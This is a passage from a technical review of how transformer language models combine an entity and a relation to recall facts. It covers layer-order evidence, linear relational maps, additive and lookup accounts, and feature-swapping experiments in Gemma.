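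The order that Fierro and colleagues found at the last token in EuroLLM and XGLM is therefore relation, then language, then answer. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their own result, in which the language came before the concept, but the two experiments compare different things. The prompts used by Dumas and colleagues all ask for a translation and only the language varies, so the output language is itself the relation. In both experiments, information specific to the entity reaches the last token after the model has determined the relation.

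This order is not strict. Fierro and colleagues also stopped the last token from attending to particular tokens, over a sliding window of about a fifth of the layers. Blocking the entity did the most damage in the later layers, as expected, but blocking the other tokens did damage throughout. In EuroLLM, the damage from blocking these other tokens peaked in the early layers and again in the later ones. So information from the relation words probably starts reaching the last token before information from the entity does, and continues or resumes afterwards. These other tokens include more than the relation words, so the second peak may partly reflect something else, such as the output language.

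The staged order may depend on a model's architecture. Fierro and colleagues also tested mT5, in which one stack of layers, the encoder, finishes processing the question before a second stack, the decoder, produces the answer. Its last token received the relation and the output language at about the same depth, the relation in decoder layers 15 to 21 of 24 and the language in layers 15 to 19. Fierro and colleagues suggest that in other models the vectors at earlier tokens keep changing from layer to layer, so the last token learns to read each piece of information when it is most developed. In mT5, the encoder's finished vectors are available at every decoder layer, so there is no advantage in reading them later.

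The same explanation might cover the late arrival of the entity, since a name needs more processing than a word like "capital", but it is hard to reconcile with the early end points that Hochman and colleagues found. If an entity's vector is usually good enough to answer the question at 14% to 22% depth, it is not clear why the entity reaches the last token only at 50%. The delay could instead occur because the model has few attention heads in its lower layers that fetch entities. These figures come from different models, so a direct comparison would need both measurements in the same model.

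### Why layer numbers can mislead

Comparing measurements of the same kind removes the apparent conflict over entities, but it does not explain why Gemma's relation components begin at half depth or later, while in other models the relation reaches the last token much earlier. Several features of the measurements could be responsible for this difference.

A country feature in the first layer may represent little more than the word "China". By the same standard, the relation is also present in the first layer, since the prompt contains the words "capital city". The relation component starts late only because it excludes any early-layer features that respond to those words. Entities may therefore appear earlier than relations because the first layers are counted for entities but not for relations.

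The prompts that Deng and colleagues used to select components could explain why the early relation features were excluded. Their worked examples repeat the words "capital city" and show what kind of answer the model should give. If an ablation removed the early features for "capital", the model could still infer the relation from the example answers Lima, Seoul and Riyadh. The features would then look unimportant because removing them had little effect on the output, even if the model normally used them. The model could not recover the country this way, because the examples don't indicate which country the final question is about.

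The method may also miss weak signals, because it keeps only the five strongest features at each token. In the lower layers, the strongest features at the last token may concern the word "is" or the form of the sentence. A relation signal could already be present there, and useful to later layers, but too weak to rank in the top five. The component would then begin at the layer where the relation enters the top five, possibly well after the signal first appears.

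The range of layers a component spans is also hard to interpret. We can't tell from residual-stream features which layer wrote the information, so the long China component may be a single early signal that persists through later layers. The Nigeria component could stop midway because the network no longer carries the country's identity in the same form. It could also stop because its later features fall below the 0.9 correlation needed for an edge, in which case the information might still be there.

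Late features can also have large measured effects even if they play a minor part in recall, because the network has few layers left to compensate for a change near the top. This can't be the whole explanation for the trends in Gemma, since the effects of the translation-language features fall with depth. Late features may also play a different role from early ones. A feature active just before the model writes "Yuan" might represent the question about money, or that a currency is about to follow. The second would be closer to a property of the answer than to the relation as an input.

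Two earlier results suggest that the late components do not carry the whole relation. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, so a relation vector apparently has to be present earlier to guide recall. Deng and colleagues found that Gemma still assigned "Yuan" 59% probability after they removed the currency component. Both results could be explained if something in earlier layers also carries the relation and the coactivation method missed it.

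### How the intervention affects the apparent depth

Activation patching can also make information seem to arrive later than it does. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the last token's vector at layer 5, they left the rest of the second prompt intact, so later layers could still retrieve the original language from it. If those layers did so, the inserted language would have no effect even if the vector contained it at layer 5. Layer 12 is therefore the earliest layer at which the inserted language survives, but the last token may first receive the language before then.

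Dumas and colleagues tried to rule this out with a prompt that defined no task. It kept the layout of the translation prompt but labelled the languages "A" and "B" and put each word in a random language. Inserting the last token's vector from this prompt at layers 0 to 11 did not lower accuracy. They conclude that the last token holds no information specific to the translation at these depths. But the result is equally consistent with the model having such information there and reading it again later, so it shows only that the model doesn't depend on the early copy.

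Wang and colleagues used two methods on Mistral 7B and got different results. When they garbled the relation words and then restored vectors, they found an effect from the fifth layer. When they instead moved the vectors into an intact prompt with a different relation, replacements ending in layers 5 to 8 produced the intended answer in only 2% to 8% of cases, depending on the relation. Replacements ending in layers 9 to 17 produced it in over 80%. Later layers may have read the original relation again from the intact prompt, which they could not do when its words were garbled. The early signal may also be too incomplete to work in another prompt. Either way, some of the gap between 13% depth in Mistral and 38% in Llama 2 probably comes from the method and not from the models.

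Estimates of the depth at which the entity reaches the last token depend less on the method. In Mistral, restoring vectors and moving them both gave about half depth, and Dumas and colleagues found the same for words in Llama 2.

### Whether the order of the prompt matters

Deng and colleagues' country prompts state the relation before the country, so a relation feature might fire at "capital", at "China" or at "is". The components pool all these tokens, so their depth doesn't show which token the feature fired at. Wang and colleagues put the entity first, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". Dumas and colleagues put the word before the final language label, but their examples had already established the output language. Fierro and colleagues used both orders.

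In all three patching studies, the relation generally appeared at the last token in earlier layers than the entity, so this order does not depend on one way of phrasing the question. But the studies dealt mainly with facts and single-word translations, so the order may not hold for every task that can be written as an entity and a relation.

For typical factual questions, the evidence supports a limited claim about order. The entity's identity is present at its own token from the first layer, and the network adds information about the entity there over the early and middle layers. Information about the relation starts to reach the last token before information about the entity, which becomes important there from around half depth. "Entities early, relations late" describes the components in Gemma, but it poorly describes the order in which the last token receives information.

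It is still unclear whether relations appear later in Gemma than in other models. One experiment could settle this by separating Gemma's components by token position. Researchers would corrupt the relation words in "The capital city of China is", restore the last token's vector one layer at a time, and record the layer at which the probability of "Beijing" recovers. They would then corrupt the country instead, and repeat both tests on "China has the capital city". The prompts should contain no worked examples, since these would also supply the relation.

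If restoring the relation helped well before the network's midpoint, the coactivation method must have missed an earlier stage of relation processing, and the late components would be only the last stage. If restoring the relation helped only in the upper half, Gemma would differ from Mistral and Llama 2, and the order in depth would depend on the model. Recording which relation features are active at the last token during the same runs would show whether the late components represent the question itself or the kind of answer the model is about to give.

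## How an entity and a relation are combined into an answer

From around the middle layers, the last token of "The capital city of China is" has access to both the relation and the entity, and the model has to combine them to produce "Beijing". Researchers have described this step as a linear map applied to the entity, a sum of separate signals, a lookup in the weights, or a selection among attributes that the entity's vector already holds. These accounts put the link between China and Beijing in different places, so they also differ on how separable entities and relations are.

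### A relation as a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations the computation from entity to answer is close to a linear formula:

object ≈ W · entity + b

Here "entity" is the vector at the entity's last token in a middle layer, and "object" is the final vector at the last token of the prompt. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which summarise what the layers in between do to the entity's vector for a prompt about, say, a capital. Neither W nor b is stored in the network.

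Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b without training anything. For each of eight entities, they computed the Jacobian J, a table of how much every entry of the object vector changes when an entry of the entity's vector changes slightly. If the computation were exactly linear, every entity would have the same Jacobian, and that would be W. In practice the Jacobians differ, so they took averages:

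W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (objectᵢ − Jᵢ · entityᵢ)

They tested each map on new entities and measured its *faithfulness*, the share of cases in which its top token matched the model's. They then multiplied W by a constant because the first maps responded too weakly to differences between entities. In GPT-J, a constant of 2.25 raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%.

The test covered 47 relations and used only facts that GPT-J gets right. For 48% of the relations, the map's output matched the model's for most entities. Faithfulness was 84% to 87% for countries' capitals, depending on the wording of the prompt, and 41% to 46% for people's occupations. For company CEOs it never exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

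Where the maps work, the entity's vector seems to contain the answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The maps did about as well on vectors from prompts that consisted of the entity's name alone, but much worse on the name's initial embedding, so the early layers must add information that the maps use. The answer can also be present when the model doesn't give it. Hernandez and colleagues used prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then left the same sentence unfinished. GPT-J's top answer was the true one in 2% of these cases. The relation's map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the entity, gave the true answer in 54%.

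To test whether the model uses this information, they inverted the maps. If GPT-J outputs that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, the inverse of W gives the change to his vector that should produce "guitar" instead. These edits succeeded in 81% of cases on average. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used inverted maps to find a direction for each relation-object pair, such as "located in France". In Llama 2 7B, these directions gave the right object for 81% of entities on average, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier.

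### Why the map works for some relations

One explanation for the failures is that models compute relations like "company CEO" less linearly. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that the entity's vector matters more. In OLMo-3-7B, a fully open model, they found the same spread in faithfulness, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. They then tried to predict these figures with a tool given no information about the relation.

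Rohweder and colleagues' "entity lens" is a Jacobian computed on the neutral prompt "China is known for", averaged over other entities of the same type. Applied to China's vector, it ranks the words that the model is likely to produce about China in general. For each relation, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the model's answers. Over 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. A linear map therefore tends to work when the model is likely to produce the answer even if the prompt names only the entity and not the relation.

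The lens is a poor predictor of how well the linear maps do when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. A map from first names to genders can succeed because there are only two possible answers, even though no name is "known for" its gender. For fathers, mothers and CEOs, the maps did worse than the lens predicted. These results are correlational, and Rohweder and colleagues did not test whether the maps rely on the information that the lens reads.

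Some failures come from the measurements. Faithfulness depends only on the first token of an answer, and 58% of the fathers' names in the dataset share their first token with another father's name. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" in 54 of 91 cases, so a map can score well on this relation without identifying any university. Names can also be ambiguous. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens produced words about machining, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. This ambiguity might partly explain why the constellation relation worked poorly when Wang and colleagues transplanted its vector, even though probes read it easily.

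### Adding one vector

A simpler version of the linear map leaves out W and adds the same vector to every entity:

object ≈ entity + b

In older word embeddings, the difference between a country's vector and its capital's was similar for many countries, so adding that difference to the vector for "France" gave a vector close to the one for "Paris". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argued in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-Style Vector Arithmetic* that language models compute some answers this way. A relation computed this way would be about as separable from the entity as possible, since the same vector would represent it for every entity.

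Hernandez and colleagues tested this rule on their 47 relations, setting b to the average difference between the object and entity vectors. The rule was less faithful than the full map in every category of relation. However, they added b directly to a vector from a middle layer, which may store information in a different form from the final layer. A fairer test would first convert the entity's vector into the final layer's form, then measure how much of W is specific to the relation.

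Rohweder and colleagues tried this by mixing parts of different maps. They kept the vector b for capitals but took W from the map for largest cities, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They did the same with athletes' sports and playing positions. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave:

| Vector b from | Entities | W from the same relation | W from the paired relation | W from the neutral prompt | No W |
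|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the capital vector b, the map still produces 12 capitals when W comes from the largest-city relation. So b carries most of what distinguishes one relation from its partner, and W mostly converts the entity's vector into a form the final layer can use. Even a neutral W, estimated without any relation, works well for the athletes, but less well for cities. Rohweder and colleagues also found that results with the neutral W were unstable, with between 7 and 20 of the 24 positions right depending on which example athletes were used to estimate b.

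If W doesn't depend on the relation, the linear map's output is the sum of a vector that depends only on the entity and a vector that depends only on the relation. The model turns the final vector into word scores by another linear step (apart from a rescaling), so each word's score is also the sum of an entity part and a relation part.

### A sum of separate signals

Chughtai and colleagues arrived at a sum from the opposite direction, by taking a model's output apart. Because each head and MLP adds to the residual stream, one can compute separately how much each of them raises or lowers the score of every word. They did this in Pythia-2.8b, and also split each head's contribution by the token it came from. On their account,

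score(answer) = entity signals(answer) + relation signals(answer)

"Summing Up the Facts" calls recall additive if several components each independently raise the correct answer's score, those components raise the scores of different sets of words, and the correct answer has the highest total score even when no single component scores it highest.

A small example shows how this works. The numbers are invented. The prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", and the model chooses between four words:

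| Word | Signal from "Colosseum" | Signal from "country" | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 | 11% |
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 84% |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| France | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |

The Colosseum signal alone would give "Rome", and the country signal alone would support Italy and France equally. Italy has the highest total because both signals support it. If the prompt were about the Eiffel Tower, with 4 for Paris and 3 for France, France would have the highest total. If an experimenter replaced half of the Colosseum signal with half of the Eiffel Tower signal, Italy and France would tie at 4.5.

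Chughtai and colleagues found heads that behave like each column. They called a head a subject head if, on average, it contributed more than ten times as much to the right answer from the entity's tokens as from the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the question is. In response to "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, and for capitals they favour much the same cities whichever country the prompt names. Patching the outputs of the main relation heads did not reduce performance on average, so these heads don't seem to need information about the entity. Some MLPs also raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind.

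This would explain why capitals scored highly when Todd and colleagues scored their capital-city vector directly against the vocabulary. It also counts against a pure selector, in which the relation only determines where to look and contains no capitals.

The separation is incomplete because some "mixed" heads contribute both kinds of signal. These heads read the relation's tokens, where earlier layers have often already copied information about the entity. Some subject heads also depend indirectly on the relation, because it affects how strongly they attend to the entity. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models. The method counts only what a component contributes directly to the output, so it misses components that work by changing what later layers compute.

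### What a sum cannot store

A pure sum cannot represent every set of facts. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, use a small invented corpus that happens to contain a counterexample:

| | Born in | Worked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
| Alice | New York | Boston |

Suppose each score is the sum of an entity signal and a relation signal. Both birthplace questions get the same relation signal, so the model can answer "Boston" for Jack and "New York" for Alice only if Jack's entity signal favours Boston over New York more than Alice's does. By the same reasoning, the workplace questions require Alice's entity signal to favour Boston over New York more than Jack's does, so no choice of numbers satisfies both conditions.

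To store these four facts, the network has to let the relation change how it reads the entity. A different W for each relation would do this, and so would a head that attends to different parts of the entity's information depending on the question. The mixed heads in Pythia may do this.

Facts about countries rarely create this problem, because the capital of one country is hardly ever the largest city of another. Facts about athletes rarely create it either, because sports and playing positions are different words. A sum is therefore enough for the pairs that Rohweder and colleagues chose, and their success with exchanged W's may not extend to birthplaces and workplaces.

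### Looking the answer up in the weights

An associative memory avoids the problem by storing each entity-relation pair separately. It uses the MLP as a lookup table whose key is the entity and the relation together:

output = V · f(K · (entity + relation))

In the key-value terms of Geva, Schuster and colleagues, each fact's key is the sum of its entity and relation vectors, and its value is the answer. Huang and colleagues construct a memory of this kind in which f squares each match. If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the input China + capital matches the key for Beijing with strength 2, because both the entity and the relation match. It matches the keys for the yuan (China + currency) and Abuja (Nigeria + capital) with strength 1. Squaring turns these strengths into 4, 1 and 1. Without the squaring, Beijing's advantage would come from adding two separate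 matches, as in the previous account. The squaring lets the network respond to the combination of entity and relation, so it can also store the facts about Jack and Alice. Huang and colleagues' full construction also has units that recover a missing entity or relation.

The drawback is that storage grows with the number of facts. Huang and colleagues' construction needs a number of MLP units proportional to the number of entities times the number of answers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) found a construction that needs less storage in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. According to Huang and colleagues, its parameter count is nearly proportional to the number of entities times the number of relations. These results show what one-layer transformers with fixed embeddings can store, but large language models may store facts differently.

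In a lookup table, the entity and relation can be separate inputs even though the weights store each entity-relation pair's fact individually. Replacing the China vector with the Nigeria vector in a prompt about capitals could therefore produce "Abuja", as the modularity hypothesis also predicts. Elhelo and colleagues found that a set of neurons and heads can support a single fact in a single question format, which fits a lookup table better than a system of reusable entity and relation components. The evidence from Meng and colleagues points to a different kind of lookup, which takes place at the entity's own token. When the entity comes before the relation in the prompt, that lookup can only use the entity as its key.

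### Selecting from what the entity already holds

Ravfogel and colleagues move the facts out of the MLP and into the entity's embedding. In their mathematical construction, every possible answer has a code made of +1s and −1s, and the vector for an entity is a row of blocks containing the codes of all its attributes. With three relations, the two input vectors are

China = [Beijing | yuan | Chinese | 0]

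capital = [0 | 0 | 0 | 1]

where the last entry of the relation vector is the number of the requested block. Attention adds the two vectors. The MLP then goes through every block, and if block k is not the requested block j, it shrinks each entry v towards zero by at least 2:

entry in the output = [v − 2|k − j|]₊ − [−v − 2|k − j|]₊

Here [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the requested block, k equals j and the entries pass through unchanged. In every other block, the entries have size 1 and become 0. The MLP therefore outputs the code for Beijing without containing any information about China or Beijing. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version with no MLP, in which each relation has an attention head that copies the right block. This version resembles the extraction by attention that Geva and colleagues described.

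For N entities and R relations, the embedding needs 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions, usually written as O(R log N). With 4,096 entities and 16 relations, it needs 1,153, and doubling the number of entities adds only 96 more. The full embedding table still grows in step with the number of facts, because each entity needs its own embedding. Only the part of the network that combines the entity and the relation stays small.

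Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts to test whether training leads to the same solution. Models with 4,096 entities learned up to 16 relations perfectly with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the construction uses. When the researchers fixed the entity embeddings at random values, so that only the rest of the network could store facts, learning 16 relations required 512 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grew logarithmically with the number of entities when the embeddings were trained, and much faster when they were fixed.

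The best evidence that the trained MLP is a general selector comes from replacing all the facts at once:

1. Train the model on random facts.
2. For each relation, fit a linear map that reads the attribute from the entity's embedding.
3. Draw a completely new set of random facts, and freeze everything except the entity embeddings.
4. Calculate new embeddings from which the same linear maps would read the new attributes.
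5. Ask the model about the new facts without training it further.

The frozen model reached what Ravfogel and colleagues call substantial accuracy, whereas an MLP that had memorised the old facts should answer at chance level. The same procedure failed in models trained with fixed random embeddings. Because the new embeddings are calculated rather than learned, the experiment shows that the selector can read any facts in the right format, but not that a model learning new facts would write them in that format.

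The errors of models with too few dimensions support the same conclusion. At 48 dimensions, accuracy was 59%, and in 84% of the errors the model gave another attribute of the right entity, as if it had answered "yuan" when asked for China's capital. If errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind. In models with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% were.

Real language models don't have one embedding per entity, since most names span several tokens, so the collection of attributes would have to form in later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this collection in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained linear probes to predict an attribute's output vector from the vector at the entity's last token. On facts from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text with Wikidata, probes in three of the models ranked the right answer first for 53% to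 55% of the facts each model could recall. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%.

These probes are correlational, and part of their success may come from the names themselves. A person's name often indicates their language or country, so a probe could guess many attributes even if the model hadn't stored them. In the data on people, the probes scored 0.44 at the bottom of the network, on a measure where 1 means that the right answer always comes first. At the best layer they averaged 0.69. This increase is better evidence of stored attributes than the best-layer score alone. The toy models avoid this problem because their facts are random.

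### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about three changes: removing the relation signal, swapping the entity's signal for another's, and learning a new fact.

| Account | Relation signal removed | Entity swapped | New fact learned | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Answer still readable in the entity's vector | New entity's answer | Entity's vector changes, W and b stay the same | Pretrained models |
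| Sum of signals | Entity's strongest associations lead | New entity's answer, with competition from the old one if the swap is partial | Entity's signals change | Pretrained models, mainly Pythia-2.8b |
| Lookup in weights | All of the entity's facts match equally | New entity's answer | Weights gain an entry for that pair | Mathematical constructions and toy models |
| Selector | Answer still readable in the entity's vector, but not selected | New entity's answer | Entity's vector changes, selector stays the same | Toy models, with correlational support in pretrained ones |

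Swapping the entity is the least informative of the three, because every account predicts that a complete swap will produce the new entity's answer. A successful swap supports the claim that the model represents the entity separately from the relation, but it gives little evidence about where the facts are.

Removing the relation from the prompt is a more useful test, and the results are evidence against a lookup that depends on entity and relation together, at least for relations such as capitals. Such a lookup could produce "Beijing" only after the request for a capital had appeared in the prompt, but the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues can extract attributes from a prompt that contains only the entity's name. However, no linear map could recover a company's CEO from the company's vector. The model might look up CEOs using the company and the relation together, or hold them in a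 form that a linear map can't extract.

Deng and colleagues' relation ablations can't settle whether this prediction is correct, because some relation signal must have survived at least one of them. On all four accounts, a model with no relation signal would respond identically to questions about China's capital and its currency, but Gemma's responses still differed.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, removed the relation cue more thoroughly in a two-layer toy model. They trained it on 256 entities with eight attributes each, in sequences where the tokens between entity and attribute indicated which attribute came next. The model learned the facts, but when they removed those tokens and provided only example pairs, like "Colosseum, Italy", accuracy fell almost to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on half of the entities to infer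 the relation from examples, and it could then answer for the other half too. So the model had kept the facts and only lacked a way to work out which attribute to give.

This result fits both a selector that all entities share and a lookup table. Huang and colleagues obtained a similar result in a model whose MLP was a lookup table by design. They left the table unchanged and trained only the attention to infer the relation, and as few as eight training sequences often gave high accuracy. Under both accounts, inferring a relation can therefore be separated from storing facts.

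The strongest test would be to teach a model a new fact and find out what changed. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model on an invented fact about China's capital, then patch the new vector at "China" into the original model. If the original model then gave the invented answer, the entity's vector would carry the new fact, as the linear map and selector accounts predict. If it still answered "Beijing", the new fact would depend on changes in how the later layers use that vector, which would be evidence for a lookup.

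The accounts may also describe successive stages of one process. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that lookups in the early and middle layers could add attributes to the entity's vector, and that the relation could then select among them. The sum of signals would fit into the second stage, since a head that extracts "Berlin" from Germany's vector can work alongside one that makes all capitals more likely. On this combined view, the weights would store facts by entity, in the rows of the grid. The relation would favour one kind of answer and, where that isn't enough to decide between Boston and New York, would change what the attention heads extract.

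## Whether swapping components gives the predicted answer

The main accounts of how a model combines an entity with a relation all predict that replacing the model's China component with its Nigeria component will change the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". If the modularity hypothesis is right, swapping the relation, or both the entity and the relation, should change the answer just as predictably. Deng and colleagues tested all of these swaps within their three tasks.

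### How the swaps work

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of China?" and the aim is to make the model answer for Nigeria. The procedure has three steps:

1. Set every feature in the China component to zero.
2. Raise every feature in the Nigeria component by a fixed fraction of the highest activation it reached while the researchers were collecting activations. This fraction is the steering strength.
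3. Let the model generate up to five tokens, and count a success if they contain an accepted answer for Nigeria's capital.

Deng and colleagues swap the relation in the same way, using two relation components, such as capital and currency. In a joint swap, they silence the question's entity and relation components and amplify a new one of each. The test questions contain no worked examples, so the new answer can't come from a pattern in such examples.

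The scoring is fairly generous. In translation, an output that begins with a correct word counts even if it continues into a different one, so "Rotwein" (red wine) is accepted for "red". Deng and colleagues also added accepted answers after inspecting outputs that earlier lists had marked wrong. Some swaps would count as successes even if they had no effect, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and Nigeria, the UK and the US share English as their listed language. These make up only 12 of the 270 country swaps, and leaving them out would lower the success rate by less than one percentage point.

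The choice of steering strength matters more. Deng and colleagues tried 20 strengths from 0.05 to 1 and kept the one with the highest success rate on the same questions they report. For joint swaps, they tried nine pairs of strengths close to the best single ones. The published rates are therefore the best they found, and new questions might give lower ones. The next table shows success rates in per cent at some of the strengths:

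| Strength | Swap country | Swap country relation | Swap word to translate | Swap output language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87 | 17 | 75 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 96 | 60 | 51 | 35 |
| 0.15 | 84 | 68 | 18 | 73 |
| 0.20 | 54 | 67 | 9 | 94 |
| 0.40 | 15 | 93 | 0 | 98 |
| 1.00 | 18 | 63 | 3 | 2 |

Country swaps work only in a narrow range of intervention strengths. Word swaps work best at the lowest strength tested, so an even lower one might have worked better. Relation swaps need a higher strength and work over a wider range. One likely reason is that entity components tend to cover more layers. The residual stream carries the increase at one layer into the next, where the intervention adds another, so a strength of 0.1 repeated over twenty layers may add up to a large change.

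### How often the swaps succeed

At the best strengths, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task and method | Swap entity or word | Swap relation | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, Gemma 2 2B | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Word translation, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb transformation, Gemma 2 2B | 48 | 23 | 19 |
| Country facts, Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 97 | 92 |
| Country facts, Gemma 2 2B, one feature per component | 83 | 83 | 75 |
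| Word translation, Gemma 2 2B, transcoders | – | about 27 | – |

For country facts, swapping components usually gives the predicted answer in both sizes of Gemma, but some swaps often fail. Joint swaps towards Japan's currency succeeded 22% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. For Russia's currency, the rates were 50% and 11%, so the larger model is not better at every swap.

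In the single-feature version, Deng and colleagues replaced each component with the one feature whose removal changed the output most. They take the drop of 10 to 15 points as evidence that a country or relation is spread over a population of features. But a success rate of 83% with a single feature is still high, as we would expect if a country component were largely one signal that the dictionaries of successive layers each capture again. The comparison may also be unfair to single features, because Deng and colleagues don't report tuning a separate strength for them, and one feature may need a higher strength than a group.

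The transcoder trial tested only swaps between French, German and Spanish. Deng and colleagues had to lower the correlation threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 to find components, and then removed the features the languages shared. The best strength was 13, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary components.

### From China to Nigeria

In one joint swap, Deng and colleagues ask the model for China's currency while silencing the China and currency components and amplifying the ones for Nigeria and capital city. The model then gives "Abuja" a probability of 70% and "Lagos" 25%. If they amplify the language component instead of the capital city component, "English" gets 96%.

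Success rates don't show how closely a steered model resembles one that someone has actually asked about Nigeria. For that, we can compare the probabilities. The table gives the leading answers in per cent:

| Wanted answer for Nigeria | Intact model, asked about Nigeria | Asked the same about China, country swapped | Asked something else about China, both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Abuja 85, Lagos 11 | Abuja 87, Nigeria 5 | From currency: Abuja 70, Lagos 25. From language: Lagos 73, Abuja 23 |
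| Currency | Naira 93, N 3 | Naira 75, naira 8 | From capital: Nigeria 43, Naira 30. From language: Naira 48, Nigeria 17 |
| Language | English 72, Ha 11 | English 71, Yoruba 6 | From capital: English 75, Yoruba 4. From currency: English 96, Yoruba 1 |

When only the country changes, the steered model's output is close to the intact model's. For Nigeria's language, both models give "English" almost the same probability and include Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo in their top five answers. This similarity is more informative than a high success rate, because steering the model towards anything Nigerian in general could also produce "English" but would be unlikely to reproduce its normal probability and the same other languages.

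The joint swaps reproduce the intact model less well, and their results depend on the original question. One original question was about China's currency and the other about its language, and "Abuja" ranks first in one case and "Lagos" in the other. The two results should be the same if the ablation had removed the original relation completely. The "Lagos" result still counts as a success because the model's full answer contains the names of both cities.

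Traces of the old relation also remain when the country stays the same. After a swap from China's language to its currency, "Yuan" ranks first with only 12%, and "Chinese" is still in the top five with 6%. Swaps to the capital leave much less of the old relation, with "Beijing" at 96%.

### Whether the two swaps interfere

If the entity and the relation are separate parts, swapping one should not affect how well the other swap works. Deng and colleagues don't test this directly, but their success rates permit a rough check. If a country swap succeeds with probability p and a relation swap with probability q, and the two don't interfere, a joint swap should succeed with probability of about p × q. All figures are in per cent:

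| Target relation | Entity swap alone | Relation swap alone | Product | Joint swap observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Currency | 93 | 85 | 79 | 77 |
| Main language | 96 | 95 | 91 | 93 |
| Into Spanish | 74 | 100 | 74 | 57 |
| Into French | 74 | 95 | 70 | 69 |
| Into German | 78 | 100 | 78 | 67 |
| Capitalised form | 18 | 31 | 6 | 16 |
| First letter | 57 | 81 | 46 | 79 |

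(For synonym, antonym and past tense, the relation swap never worked alone, so the product is zero. The joint rates were 2%, 0% and 0%.)

For country facts, the joint rates are all within two points of the product, as modularity predicts. Translation into French also fits the prediction, but the joint rates for translation into Spanish and German are lower than predicted, and those for first letters are much higher.

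Multiplying the rates assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated, but a word that is hard to swap might also be one for which the relation is hard to swap. If we assume only that a joint swap works exactly when both single swaps would, its success rate must lie between p + q − 1 and the lower of p and q, where p and q are the success rates of the single swaps. For Spanish, the relation swap always works, so both limits are 74%. The observed 57% is well below that, so the word swap and the language swap seem to interfere with each other. For first letters, the limits are 38% and 57%, and the observed 79% is above the upper limit.

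The excess for first letters probably comes from how Deng and colleagues chose the verb components. They used the component from each specific combination of verb and relation because it steered better than keeping only what a relation's components had in common across prompts. The component for the first letter of "possess" may therefore contain features for the letter P as well as for the request. If so, amplifying it would produce the right answer even without the "possess" component.

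The strength tests support this explanation. When Deng and colleagues swapped both parts in the verb task but gave the new verb a strength of zero, 15% to 16% of swaps still succeeded, compared with 19% at the best strengths. In translation, the same change reduced success to 1%. The relation component for verbs therefore seems to supply much of the answer itself, and a mixed component explains the high rate for first letters better than two separate parts that combine do.

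The close agreement for country facts also needs some care, since the joint swaps used higher strengths than the single ones. At equal strengths, the agreement is less regular:

| Country strength, relation strength | Product of single rates | Joint swap observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.40 | 81% | 78% |
| 0.10, 0.40 | 89% | 85% |
| 0.15, 0.40 | 78% | 88% |
| 0.15, 0.45 | 77% | 90% |

At a strength of 0.15, the country swap works less often alone than with a relation swap. A push towards Nigeria that strong may outweigh the part of the question that specifies, for example, a currency, and amplifying the currency component may correct this. This would fit the additive view of Chughtai and colleagues. The country and relation components could then be separate in the network and still depend on each other's strength at the output.

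This evidence is only suggestive, because the country task has ten countries and Deng and colleagues give no margins of error. Rates close to 100% also make interference hard to detect, especially when a partly correct answer can count as a success. A better test would fix the strengths on one set of countries, then check on new countries whether each joint swap succeeds exactly where both single swaps do.

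### Why some relations can't be swapped in

Swaps failed most consistently for synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. When Deng and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each relation, the success rate rose to 50% for capitalisation and 87.5% for first letters, but it reached only 3.1% for the past tense and stayed at zero for synonyms and antonyms. About three quarters of the failed relation swaps in the verb task produced nonsense, such as the word "few" repeated several times.

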